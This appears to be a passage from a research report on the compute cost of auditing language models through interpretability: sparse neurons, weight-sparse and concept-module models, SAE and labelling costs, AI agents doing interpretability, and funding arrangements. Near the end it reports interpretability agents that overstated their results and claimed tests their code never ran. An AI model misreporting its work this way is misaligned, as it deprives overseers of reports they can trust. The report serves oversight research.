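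Tigges and colleagues took all their sparsity figures from one model and left its shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, it found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less so than Goodfire's headline figure suggests.

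These are the counts needed to preserve all of the model's predictions. Explaining one behaviour takes far fewer neurons, as the 100-neuron circuit for verbs shows. Explaining why a model deceived someone over a long conversation could require many more than 100, and nobody has yet shown how many.

The choice of text could matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire used and whether the descriptions would hold for jailbreaks, nonsense, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual situations like these. The post sensibly suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

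Other organisations are already interested in neurons. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models (Neuronpedia, *The Residual Stream*). The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. This interest could bring in money to test the claim, though it is not evidence that the claim is true.

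### What neurons would save

If neurons are good enough, researchers don't need to train a dictionary. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would save 11,000 GPU-hours for single-layer transcoders or up to 240,000 for a CLT, along with the memory to hold them. Researchers could start tracing circuits on the day a model came out, instead of waiting for a company to release a dictionary. They would also avoid reconstruction errors, because neurons are part of the model itself.

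Using neurons would not reduce the need for white-box access, since outsiders still can't examine the neurons of a model whose weights are secret. Neuron graphs also leave attention unexplained if researchers freeze the attention patterns, as they do with a CLT. Researchers might spend more hours reading graphs, because Google's and Anthropic's results suggest that CLTs justify some of their compute by making graphs shorter. AI agents may take over much of this reading, which would replace researchers' labour with compute.

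Neurons also need descriptions. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 × 28,672 = 2.3 million neurons with two poles each, or 4.6 million poles. If another model of the same size wrote the descriptions, using 10,000 tokens for each, describing every pole would take 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 18,000 A100-hours. That is more than training the single-layer transcoders takes, but describing the transcoders' 42 million latents would take about 160,000 A100-hours.

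Agents that run experiments on each neuron use more tokens. At a million tokens per pole, describing the whole model would take about 10% of the compute used to train it. Studying only the 100 neurons in one circuit with agents would take about 40 A100-hours. Using neurons would therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to investigate a behaviour someone has already noticed, but searching an entire model for unknown problems could still take a great deal.

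## Models trained to be interpretable

Cammarata made the neurons of InceptionV1 much easier to interpret by retraining it with newer architectural features. Some developers train language models specifically to be interpretable. This uses compute from the training budget, which is usually a developer's largest, and any loss of capability makes the product worse.

### Circuits with nine connections

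In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, almost every neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream, so even simple behaviours involve many weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained to have very few connections. After each training step, OpenAI kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of weights it kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

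The models learned to write Python code, and the team tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

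The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the point where the string has to close.

One circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The model did make mistakes on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than a plausible diagram, because the researchers had no other reason to expect the mistakes.

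They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance, which confirms that the models needed them. But the circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than freezing activations at their averages. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not for the weights of dense ones.

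### Multiplying by zero

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as equally capable dense models. Much of that compute is probably used for multiplications by zero.

A GPU gets most of its speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of adjacent numbers at once. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 × 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero ones in scattered positions. The chip has to process all 32,768 weights because it can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. It could instead use its general-purpose cores to multiply only the nonzero weights. But an H100 performs about 60 trillion operations per second on those cores, compared with 989 trillion on its tensor cores, so this is faster only for very sparse models. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster when fewer than 1% of the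 weights were nonzero.

Skipping zeros would save a smaller share of compute in training than in running the model. Of the usual 6 training FLOPs per parameter per token, 4 are spent multiplying by the weights, and those could be skipped wherever a weight is zero. The other 2 are spent calculating how the error would change with each weight. Training requires this calculation even for weights that are currently zero, because it determines which ones to bring back. Skipping zeros could therefore save at most two-thirds of the training compute unless someone finds a way to approximate that calculation. Gao and colleagues think this is possible, but they built their software for quick experiments and left most such improvements for later.

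The team would like to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. Training a sparse equivalent might take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or $35 million to $350 million at $2 per H100-hour, though improvements in data and training methods since 2020 should lower that cost. The team has also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A less demanding option is to train a sparse model beside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. Both models had only four layers. For a frontier model, they suggest applying the method only to a narrow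 subject such as deception, which would take much less compute than explaining everything the model does.

### Named concepts before the output

Guide Labs, a start-up, has tried a design that wastes far less compute. Chowdhry's *Guide Labs* (2025) reports that the company had raised $9 million in seed funding by December 2025. Two months later it released an 8-billion-parameter model. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model as the first that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data.

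*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical paper from August 2026, explains the design. A concept module sits between the last layer and the output, and splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the contributions from 33,732 named concepts, u is the sum from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each possible next token splits into the same parts.

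Training the module requires text with concept labels. Guide Labs had a 24-billion-parameter model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to label about 1.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, labelling those tokens took 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling. The labels could be reused for other models. The module itself adds about 3% to the training compute at this size.

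To measure how the module affects capability, the team trained models with and without it, using main networks of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. Some were standard models that generate one token at a time. Others were diffusion models like Steerling, which fill in masked tokens in any order within a block. The team concludes that, for both types, the module raises validation loss (the average error on text left out of training) by at most a small amount that does not grow with scale.

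The evidence for this comes from narrower compute ranges than the three orders of magnitude the paper describes. The budgets it compares run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs without the module (a 17-fold range) and from 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ with it (a 31-fold range). The standard models seem to improve faster with the module, with loss falling as compute^(−0.070) instead of compute^(−0.060). The team thinks this is because the large concept library holds back the smallest models. The results are consistent with a fixed offset, but a gap that slowly grows or shrinks would be hard to detect over such short ranges.

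Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size from other organisations. Guide Labs says those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five competing models. The models differ in data and design as well as compute, so these gaps do not isolate the module's effect on performance.

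### Better scores and faithful explanations

Guide Labs measured interpretability in four ways, and all four measures improved with compute in the smaller models. The table gives the results for Steerling.

| Measure | What it checks | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the module finds the labelled concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Whether named and unnamed concepts overlap | 1.55 | 2.86 |
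| Concept contribution (maximum 1) | How much of a token's score comes from concepts | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (maximum 5) | Whether the words a concept promotes fit its name | 3.77 | 3.81 |

These measures are weak evidence of faithfulness. Because ε is defined as whatever remains, k + u + ε would equal h even if the concepts' directions were random, so this equality does not show that the model uses these concepts.

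The contribution measure has a similar weakness. For a given token, it is

(|k| + |u|) / (|k| + |u| + |ε|)

where each letter now stands for that part's effect on the token's score. Suppose named concepts add 5 to the score, unnamed ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1. The measure would be 10/11, or 91%, although the concepts cancel out and the whole net score comes from the remainder. It also gives unnamed concepts as much credit as named ones.

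A low concept loss is easy to achieve because each passage contains very few of the concepts. If a typical passage has ten labels, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0027, not much worse than Steerling's 0.002.

Two other experiments are more informative. When the team removed ε, the remainder, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 36% to 31%, so the remainder contributed to its performance. The team also used a concept's direction to steer Steerling. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept's presence in the text rose from 0.03 to 1.07, and to 1.25 after Guide Labs trained the model to respond to such changes. Many of the directions therefore affect what the model writes, but before that extra training, roughly a third of the concepts failed to activate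 at any strength.

A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. This is only partly right, because removing a concept's contribution at the output must change the token's score. But the concept module comes after all 32 layers, which may already have determined the output for reasons the named concepts don't capture. Guide Labs says it does not claim the whole model is understandable. The model's explanations are faithful to the last step of the computation, but the four measures do not show that they are faithful to the earlier steps.

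### A small penalty in loss, a large one in compute

A fixed offset in loss sounds like a fixed cost, but the compute needed to make up for it grows as models improve. Take a hypothetical offset of 0.02. For standard models, Guide Labs found that loss falls as compute^(−0.060). To lower a loss of L by 0.02, a developer must therefore multiply its training compute by

(L / (L − 0.02))^(1/0.060)

This law has no floor on the loss, so its predictions for large models are optimistic. The law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* has a floor of 1.69, and only the loss above the floor falls with compute, roughly as compute^(−0.154). The table uses this second law to predict each model's loss, then gives the extra compute under both laws.

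| Model | Predicted loss | Extra compute, no floor | Extra compute, floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.58 | 14% | 16% |
| 8 billion parameters, 1.35 trillion tokens | 2.03 | 18% | 49% |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.86 | 20% | 129% |

The last figure is very uncertain because it depends on the assumed offset and on the exact floor, which varies with the training text. If the offset were 0.002, the largest model would need about 8% more compute even with the floor.

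Analysing an ordinary model after training takes far less compute than training a model to be interpretable. Training the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 17.5 million A100-hours, or $35 million at $2 per hour. Making up for an offset of 0.02 would add $7 million to $45 million, whereas SAEs for every layer would add about $44,000. Training for interpretability could be worth the extra money if it made explanations much more reliable, but Guide Labs' measures do not establish that it does. Circuits in weight-sparse models have passed stricter tests, but the extra cost of these models is 100 to 1,000 times the whole training budget.

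### Who would pay

A developer could also accept the higher loss and release a slightly weaker model. If the compute behind the best models doubles every year, an offset that takes 20% more compute to recover would put the developer about three months behind a rival without the module, and one that takes 129% more would put it fourteen months behind.

If only one company trained its models to be interpretable, it would have to raise its prices, accept a lower profit or lose customers to rivals. Some buyers, such as lenders who have to justify their decisions, might pay extra for explanations. But many of the people who would benefit from a safer model are not its customers, so the company can't charge them. Outsiders can't easily cover the expense either. Google could train SAEs for Gemma and give them to everyone, but only a model's developer can decide how to train it.

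No frontier developer appears to have announced a flagship model of either kind. Gao and colleagues say training an interpretable frontier model with their method will be infeasible, and propose smaller models for research instead. Guide Labs could afford Steerling because the model's main training run took only about 161,000 A100-hours, or $320,000 at the same price. The 70-billion-parameter run would cost almost four times the company's seed funding.

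### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Weight-sparse transformers look like a good example of an idea that failed to catch on for this reason. Chips made for dense matrices gain little efficiency from the zeros in the models' weights, and the software that might help does not exist yet.

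Better chips would probably not be enough, though. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not make them as efficient as dense models, because it would need extra space for wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic circuit. Dense matrices therefore have a physical advantage as well as a historical one. Better chips also would not keep sparse models interpretable as they get larger.

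Researchers can also influence what chip makers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises writing algorithms for sparse hardware early, which would help create a market for it. Nvidia's chips already have a fast mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. But in theory this mode can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually got less, so it does little to close a gap of 100 to 1,000 times.

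The concept module is a useful test of Hooker's explanation because it consists mostly of dense matrix multiplications, which current chips handle well. If hardware were the main obstacle, large developers should have been quicker to adopt it. However, Steerling is a diffusion model, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for standard transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. Guide Labs had to change the usual diffusion design so that Steerling could reuse earlier computations as it generates text.

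However, Guide Labs also added the module to standard models and again reported only a small offset. A frontier developer could do the same on its existing chips, but it would lose the trained "missing token" signal that Steerling uses to trace answers to the prompt. The design is new, so large developers have had little time to try it. Hardware explains much of the difficulty with sparse weights, but the more likely obstacles to the concept module are the risk of a weaker product and doubts about what the module explains.

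## Does the cost of an audit grow faster than the model?

Large developers seem unlikely to train their flagship models to be interpretable, so auditors will mostly have to analyse ordinary models after training. Training SAEs for every layer of a model can take well under 1% of the model's own training compute. If that share grows with model size, thorough audits could become too expensive even for the developers. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues expected SAEs and related methods to need more compute on larger models, but could not say whether this compute grows more slowly than training compute (sub-linearly) or faster (supra-linearly).

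### A formula for the relative cost of SAEs

Training an SAE with M latents on activations of length d takes about 12dM FLOPs per token. Suppose researchers train one SAE at each of S sites in each of L layers, on T tokens. The total is 12dM × S × L × T. A standard transformer has about 12Ld² parameters, so training it on D tokens takes 72Ld² × D FLOPs. Dividing the first total by the second gives

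relative cost ≈ M·S·T / (6·d·D)

The number of layers cancels out because the number of SAEs and the model's training compute both grow in proportion to it. The formula omits the compute for running the model to collect activations, which adds only T/(3D) if researchers do it once.

For Gemma 2 9B, d is 3,584 and D is 8 trillion tokens. Google used three sites per layer.

| Latents per SAE | SAE training tokens | Share of the model's training compute |
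|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 0.1% |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 1.8% |
| 1,048,576 | 8 billion | 15% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 29% |

These figures are for one SAE per site, so training at five levels of sparsity would multiply them by five. Lieberum and colleagues used 16 billion tokens for their million-latent SAEs, as in the last row, but trained them only on the residual stream at three of the 42 layers. The formula gives a slightly high result here because Gemma has more parameters per layer than the standard count. Using Gemma's actual parameter count lowers the 1.8% to 1.3%.

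Within the Gemma 2 family, the SAEs' share of compute fell as the models got larger. Google's widest complete set for the 2B model had 65,536 latents per site and took about 3.6% of that model's training compute, again for one SAE per site. The widest complete set for the 9B model had 131,072 latents per site and took 1.3%. A set of that width for the 27B model would have taken about 0.4%. The main reason is that Google pretrained the three models on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens, but trained the SAEs on 8 billion each time.

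Even so, Google covered only three layers of the 27B model. A complete set would have taken about 40% more compute than the one for the 9B model, plus many more petabytes of disk. The team may have cared more about the total compute and storage than about their size relative to the model.

### How fast the dictionary has to grow

The share stays constant if M grows in proportion to d, and T in proportion to D. But a larger model probably represents more concepts, and the dictionary may have to grow much faster than d to cover them.

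Suppose a model has ten times as many parameters as its predecessor and is trained on ten times as many tokens. If its depth and width grow together, d becomes about 2.2 times as large. The change in relative cost then depends on how much wider the dictionary gets and how many more tokens the wider SAEs need. OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4 suggested that the number of tokens grows as M^0.65, while Anthropic's rough rule is that it grows in proportion to M.

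| Dictionary width multiplied by | Relative cost multiplied by, if tokens grow as M^0.65 | Relative cost multiplied by, if tokens grow as M |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (in step with activation size) | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 1.2 |
| 10 (in step with parameters) | 2.1 | 4.6 |

The break-even point comes when the dictionary is between 4.6 and 6.4 times as wide. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of latents for a given budget grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, which is consistent with a result between the two columns. They warn that this may change at larger budgets.

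Nobody seems to have measured how the number of concepts grows with model size, and OpenAI's results for the GPT-4 family aren't enough to determine it. The answer to Sharkey and colleagues' question therefore depends on which concepts the auditor wants to find. The share probably falls if common concepts are enough, but it may well rise if the auditor wants the rare ones.

The SAEs can need more compute even when their share of training compute falls. The larger model takes 100 times as much compute to train, so if the share drops to 0.17 of its old value, the SAEs still need 17 times as much as before. The developer can supply the extra compute more easily than an outside group whose budget has not grown.

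Some of an audit's resources go to storing activations, and this part may be easier to cut. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B with a fixed total number of tokens, but varied the share of unique activations from all of them to a small set repeated 128 times. Reconstruction improved quickly as the set grew, then levelled off. With 1.28 billion training tokens, a 16,000-latent SAE needed 20 to 40 million unique activations and a 128,000-latent one needed 160 to 320 million, so the requirement grew roughly in proportion to width.

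Reusing activations reduces disk use and the number of model runs, but it leaves T unchanged, so the formula gives the same answer. The reduction was also smallest for the widest dictionary, at four to eight times, compared with up to 64 times for the narrowest. Reuse also doesn't help with rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 73% chance of being absent from a set of 320 million, and repeating the set can't add it. Its absence would barely change the average reconstruction error.

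Other methods scale differently. A cross-layer transcoder's share of compute has an extra factor that grows with the number of layers. Tracing influence through a whole training corpus takes about as much compute as training the model, whatever the model's size. A probe's share shrinks as models grow, because the activation grows much more slowly than the model. A probe on one layer takes about a millionth of the compute needed to run a 2-billion-parameter model and about a ten-millionth of that needed to run a 70-billion-parameter one.

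### Circuits in larger models

Experiments have given mixed results on whether circuits are harder to find in larger models, though many researchers expect them to be. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, points out that a 70-billion-parameter model has thousands of attention heads across dozens of layers. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand could widen with scale.

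In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC, which tests one edge at a time, on five Pythia models. The task was to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The number of edges to search rose from 1,324 in the 70-million-parameter model to 80,581 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The share that ACDC kept fell from 32.9% to 2.6%, so the circuit grew only from about 440 edges to about 2,100. The circuit's slower growth may be partly illusory, because the circuits in the two largest models matched the full model's predictions less closely.

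The size of the search depends on the number of layers and heads, not directly on the number of parameters. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has fewer of both than the 410-million-parameter model, and its graph has an eighth as many edges.

This makes it possible to estimate how much compute an exact search takes relative to training. Testing an edge takes one run of the model, so the parameter count cancels and the share is edges × prompt tokens / (3D), where D is the number of training tokens. For the largest of these Pythia models, testing every edge on 1,000 prompts of 21 tokens would take about 0.2% of its training compute. Counted the same way, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of 64 heads has about 13.4 million edges. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same test would take 0.6% of its training compute, or roughly 110,000 A100-hours, for one behaviour. Testing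 a hundred behaviours would take more than 60%.

Gradient estimates avoid nearly all of this, but they did badly on the copying task. In models above 160 million parameters, circuits found with integrated gradients recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. If that happens on other tasks too, auditors of large models cannot always use gradient estimates to save compute.

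Auditors may also have to repeat each search. When Makou and colleagues ran ACDC again on similar inputs, it returned different edges that performed the same computation. In the four larger models, the edges shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. An auditor who ran one search could mistake a chance result of the search for a distinct mechanism. The 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited how many repeats the team could do even on these small models.

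*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes the strongest case that size is not the main difficulty. It compares Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computation to save memory. For each task, Venkatesh removed the most important heads one after another until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

| Model | Completing a sentence with the right name | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
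|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any trend with size. (Elsewhere in the text, the number of heads for recalling facts in the smallest Qwen model is given as eight instead of one.) Venkatesh argues that large models may therefore be easier to analyse than people assume, since most frontier models already use grouped-query attention or something similar.

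That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and the factual questions used a different prompt format for each. There is also a problem with what the test measures. In the larger Qwen models, the critical head for names and facts was in the first layer. Such a head might be necessary for processing almost any text. If so, removing it would ruin the answer without showing how the model found it.

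In 2023 Lieberum and others at DeepMind studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Venkatesh calls their evidence mixed because standard techniques still worked on a model of this size, but the team only partly understood what the components they found did. This suggests that locating a circuit scales better than explaining it.

### Labels for millions of latents

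An SAE's latents are unlabeled. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and then to predict each neuron's activations from its description. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method took a lot of compute and worked worse on larger models.

Labelling prices then fell quickly. The non-profit research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of writing a million labels at $200, excluding scoring.

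Scoring a latent's label can cost much more than writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labelled 540 latents for about $50, of which $45 went on checking the labels. For each transcoder latent, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) used about 4,000 input tokens to write an explanation and more than 22,000 to evaluate it, at a total cost of $0.0235.

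Placing one SAE with 131,072 latents at each site of Gemma 2 9B would give 16.5 million latents in total. The table applies each price to all of them.

| Source of the price | Cost per latent | Cost for 16.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues, labels only | $0.0002 | $3,300 |
| EleutherAI, with Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 | $14,000 |
| *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* | $0.0235 | $390,000 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | $0.09 | $1.5 million |

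At $2 per A100-hour, training those SAEs would cost about $32,000 and training Gemma about $2.4 million. Labeling alone is therefore a minor expense, but labeling with careful checks could cost many times as much as training the SAEs.

The cost also depends on the labelling model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes latents with structured patterns instead of sentences, estimated that labelling a set of GPT-2 SAEs would cost $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. Specialised scorers can lower the cost. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that a scorer called Jev could check 100,000 latents for $58, compared with an estimated $588 for a 70-billion-parameter model. This check asks only whether a passage should activate the latent. A more detailed check, which predicts the activation at each token, came to $931 instead of $3,600, but its cheapest version was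 less accurate on neurons.

Skipping unpromising latents saves money but risks missing interpretable ones. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. Judging a full dictionary of 2,048 latents would cost roughly $420, or $43 with a filter that first discards the less promising ones. However, the trial found only 9 interpretable latents with the filter, compared with 17 without it. If an auditor were looking for one dangerous concept, it could easily be among the eight that the filter missed.

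Whether the compute needed for labelling grows faster than the model depends mostly on the size of the model that writes the labels. If the labelling model stays the same size, the compute per latent is constant, and the total grows only with the number of latents. If it has to be as large as the model under study, the compute to label each latent grows with that model's parameter count, while the compute to train a latent on a fixed number of tokens grows only with d. Labelling then eventually takes more compute than training, as in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model's transcoders, where it took about 14 times as much.

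Some evidence suggests that larger models may need better labellers, which would make audits more expensive. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote better explanations, and EleutherAI found that open models wrote somewhat worse ones than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But concepts in a large model are not necessarily harder to describe than those in a small one, so a fixed labeller may be good enough for most latents.

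### Agents in place of researchers

Chips cannot directly speed up the human reading in an audit. Even in OpenAI's weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues needed about a day per circuit. AI agents could take over some of this work by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising the hypotheses.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used agents to improve the labels of SAE latents. The agent wrote 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, checked the real activations, and revised the label up to four times. A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the model behind the agent. This cost about $0.006 per latent, 34 times as much as writing a label in one attempt.

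That success rate is less impressive than it looks because the original label was ranked against as many as four revisions. With four, a revision would come first 80% of the time if the ranking were random. Individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one label described a latent as being about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent discovered that it responded to informal French.

Explaining a circuit is harder because the parts work together. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers built to contain known circuits. The agents had to put each component into one of five categories and work out the overall task. The best agent categorised 79% of components correctly, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. The best score for identifying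 the task was 83%. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components in a Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers.

The stronger agents usually started with a sensible hypothesis but went wrong when testing it, because their test plans were incomplete or their code failed. With GPT-5.4, only 52% of attempts to run code succeeded. The average circuit had fewer than two components, so the results provide little evidence about circuits with hundreds.

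Giving an agent more freedom to experiment does not always help. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent used an average of 14 tool calls per component, yet did about as well as the same model explaining a fixed set of results in one attempt. Both were competitive with the experts, but Claude seemed to have memorised at least one of the published answers.

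The published answers were not always right either. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A benchmark based on human explanations can therefore penalise an agent for a better answer. A new frontier model will have no published answers to compare against.

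Someone still has to check the agents' reports. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have tested components by removing them when their code showed they had not. The speaker argues that automating the research will not help much unless evaluation is automated too, and that nobody yet has good tools for evaluating the evaluators.

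Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, and Goodfire's agents did well at describing neurons in November 2026. Better agents should make fewer coding errors. They would ease the shortage of researchers but require more compute, which is easier to buy. The amount of compute depends on how many times each finding needs checking.

### More behaviours and longer transcripts

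An audit can grow even if the model stays the same size. Auditors have more behaviours to examine in an agent that can write code, send messages and spend money than in a chatbot that only answers questions. Probing for a hundred extra behaviours takes almost no additional compute, though someone has to collect examples of each. With exact circuit searches, each extra behaviour requires the compute for another full search.

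Longer transcripts are a separate problem. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, a single short prompt produced an average of 4,188 latent activations in Llama-3.2-1B and 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B. Labelling each one would cost about $98 for Llama and $122 for Gemma. The paper's method keeps only the 100 that contribute most to the answer, which lowers the cost to at most $2.35 per prompt.

If those prompts had about 20 tokens, an agent's transcript of 100,000 tokens would produce more than 20 million activations. The same latents would recur many times, so the number of labels needed would level off once every latent had one, but the number of possible links between activations would keep growing. Exact patching scales even worse, taking 10,000 times as much compute for a transcript 100 times as long.

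Labels based on short examples may also be wrong for long transcripts. Paulo and colleagues showed their labelling model passages of 32 tokens and expected it to miss latents that depend on more context. Longer passages would have meant fewer examples or a more expensive model. The labelling model would probably miss a latent that tracks a plan over hundreds of steps, which an auditor of agents would especially want to find.

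Auditors can keep the work manageable by studying only the few steps where a model did something strange, but they would then miss any problem that left no visible trace.

### Faster releases

The calculations so far are for one model. A developer's yearly spending also depends on how often it releases a new model and how much training each release involves.

More frequent releases raise the ratio of auditing compute to training compute when the releases are updates to an existing model. If the developer trains every release from scratch, both grow in the same proportion and the ratio does not change. Suppose a base model takes 100 units of compute to train and its SAEs take 1.8. Over the next year the developer releases four updates, each with 5 units of further training. Training new SAEs for all five versions takes 9 units, which is 7.5% of the 120 units used for training the models, compared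 with 1.8% for the original model alone.

Adapting the old SAEs would avoid most of the increase. If adaptation takes a tenth as much compute as training new ones, the total is about 2.5 units, or 2.1%. Google similarly adapted SAEs from base models to chat models for Gemma Scope 2. The auditor would still need to check that the old labels and thresholds fit the new model.

Reading time is harder to reduce. If an audit covers 30 circuits and each takes one person a day, the audit takes that person six working weeks. One person could keep up with a new model every six months, but not every month. More researchers or agents could study different circuits in parallel, but they couldn't shorten a single investigation nearly as much, because each experiment depends on the result of the last.

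## Funding and access arrangements that could keep costly methods in use

An outside group that wants to keep up with a developer's releases needs the same dictionaries, checks and reading time as the developer, but has a much smaller budget. No single arrangement meets all of these needs. A grant can pay a university researcher's salary but leave her without a machine that can load the model, and a free dictionary doesn't help an auditor if the model's weights are secret.

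| Arrangement | Cost it mainly covers | White-box access to frontier models for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hosting of open models | Marginal | No |
| Free collections of dictionaries | Fixed | No |
| Research grants | Labour | No |
| Public computing programmes | Fixed and marginal | No |
| Evaluators working inside a company | Labour, sometimes compute | In part |
| Legal duties to allow evaluation | Labour and marginal, at the developer's expense | Not required |
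| Compute reserved inside a company | Anything that needs compute | No, staff only |

None of these arrangements routinely pays for reference tests, although testing a sample of cases can cost surprisingly little.

### One copy of the model for everyone

A group needs at least two A100s to load a 70-billion-parameter model. If fifty groups each load their own copy, they tie up a hundred A100s, which sit idle whenever people are writing code or reading results. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with public money, loads a model once and lets many researchers send experiments to it.

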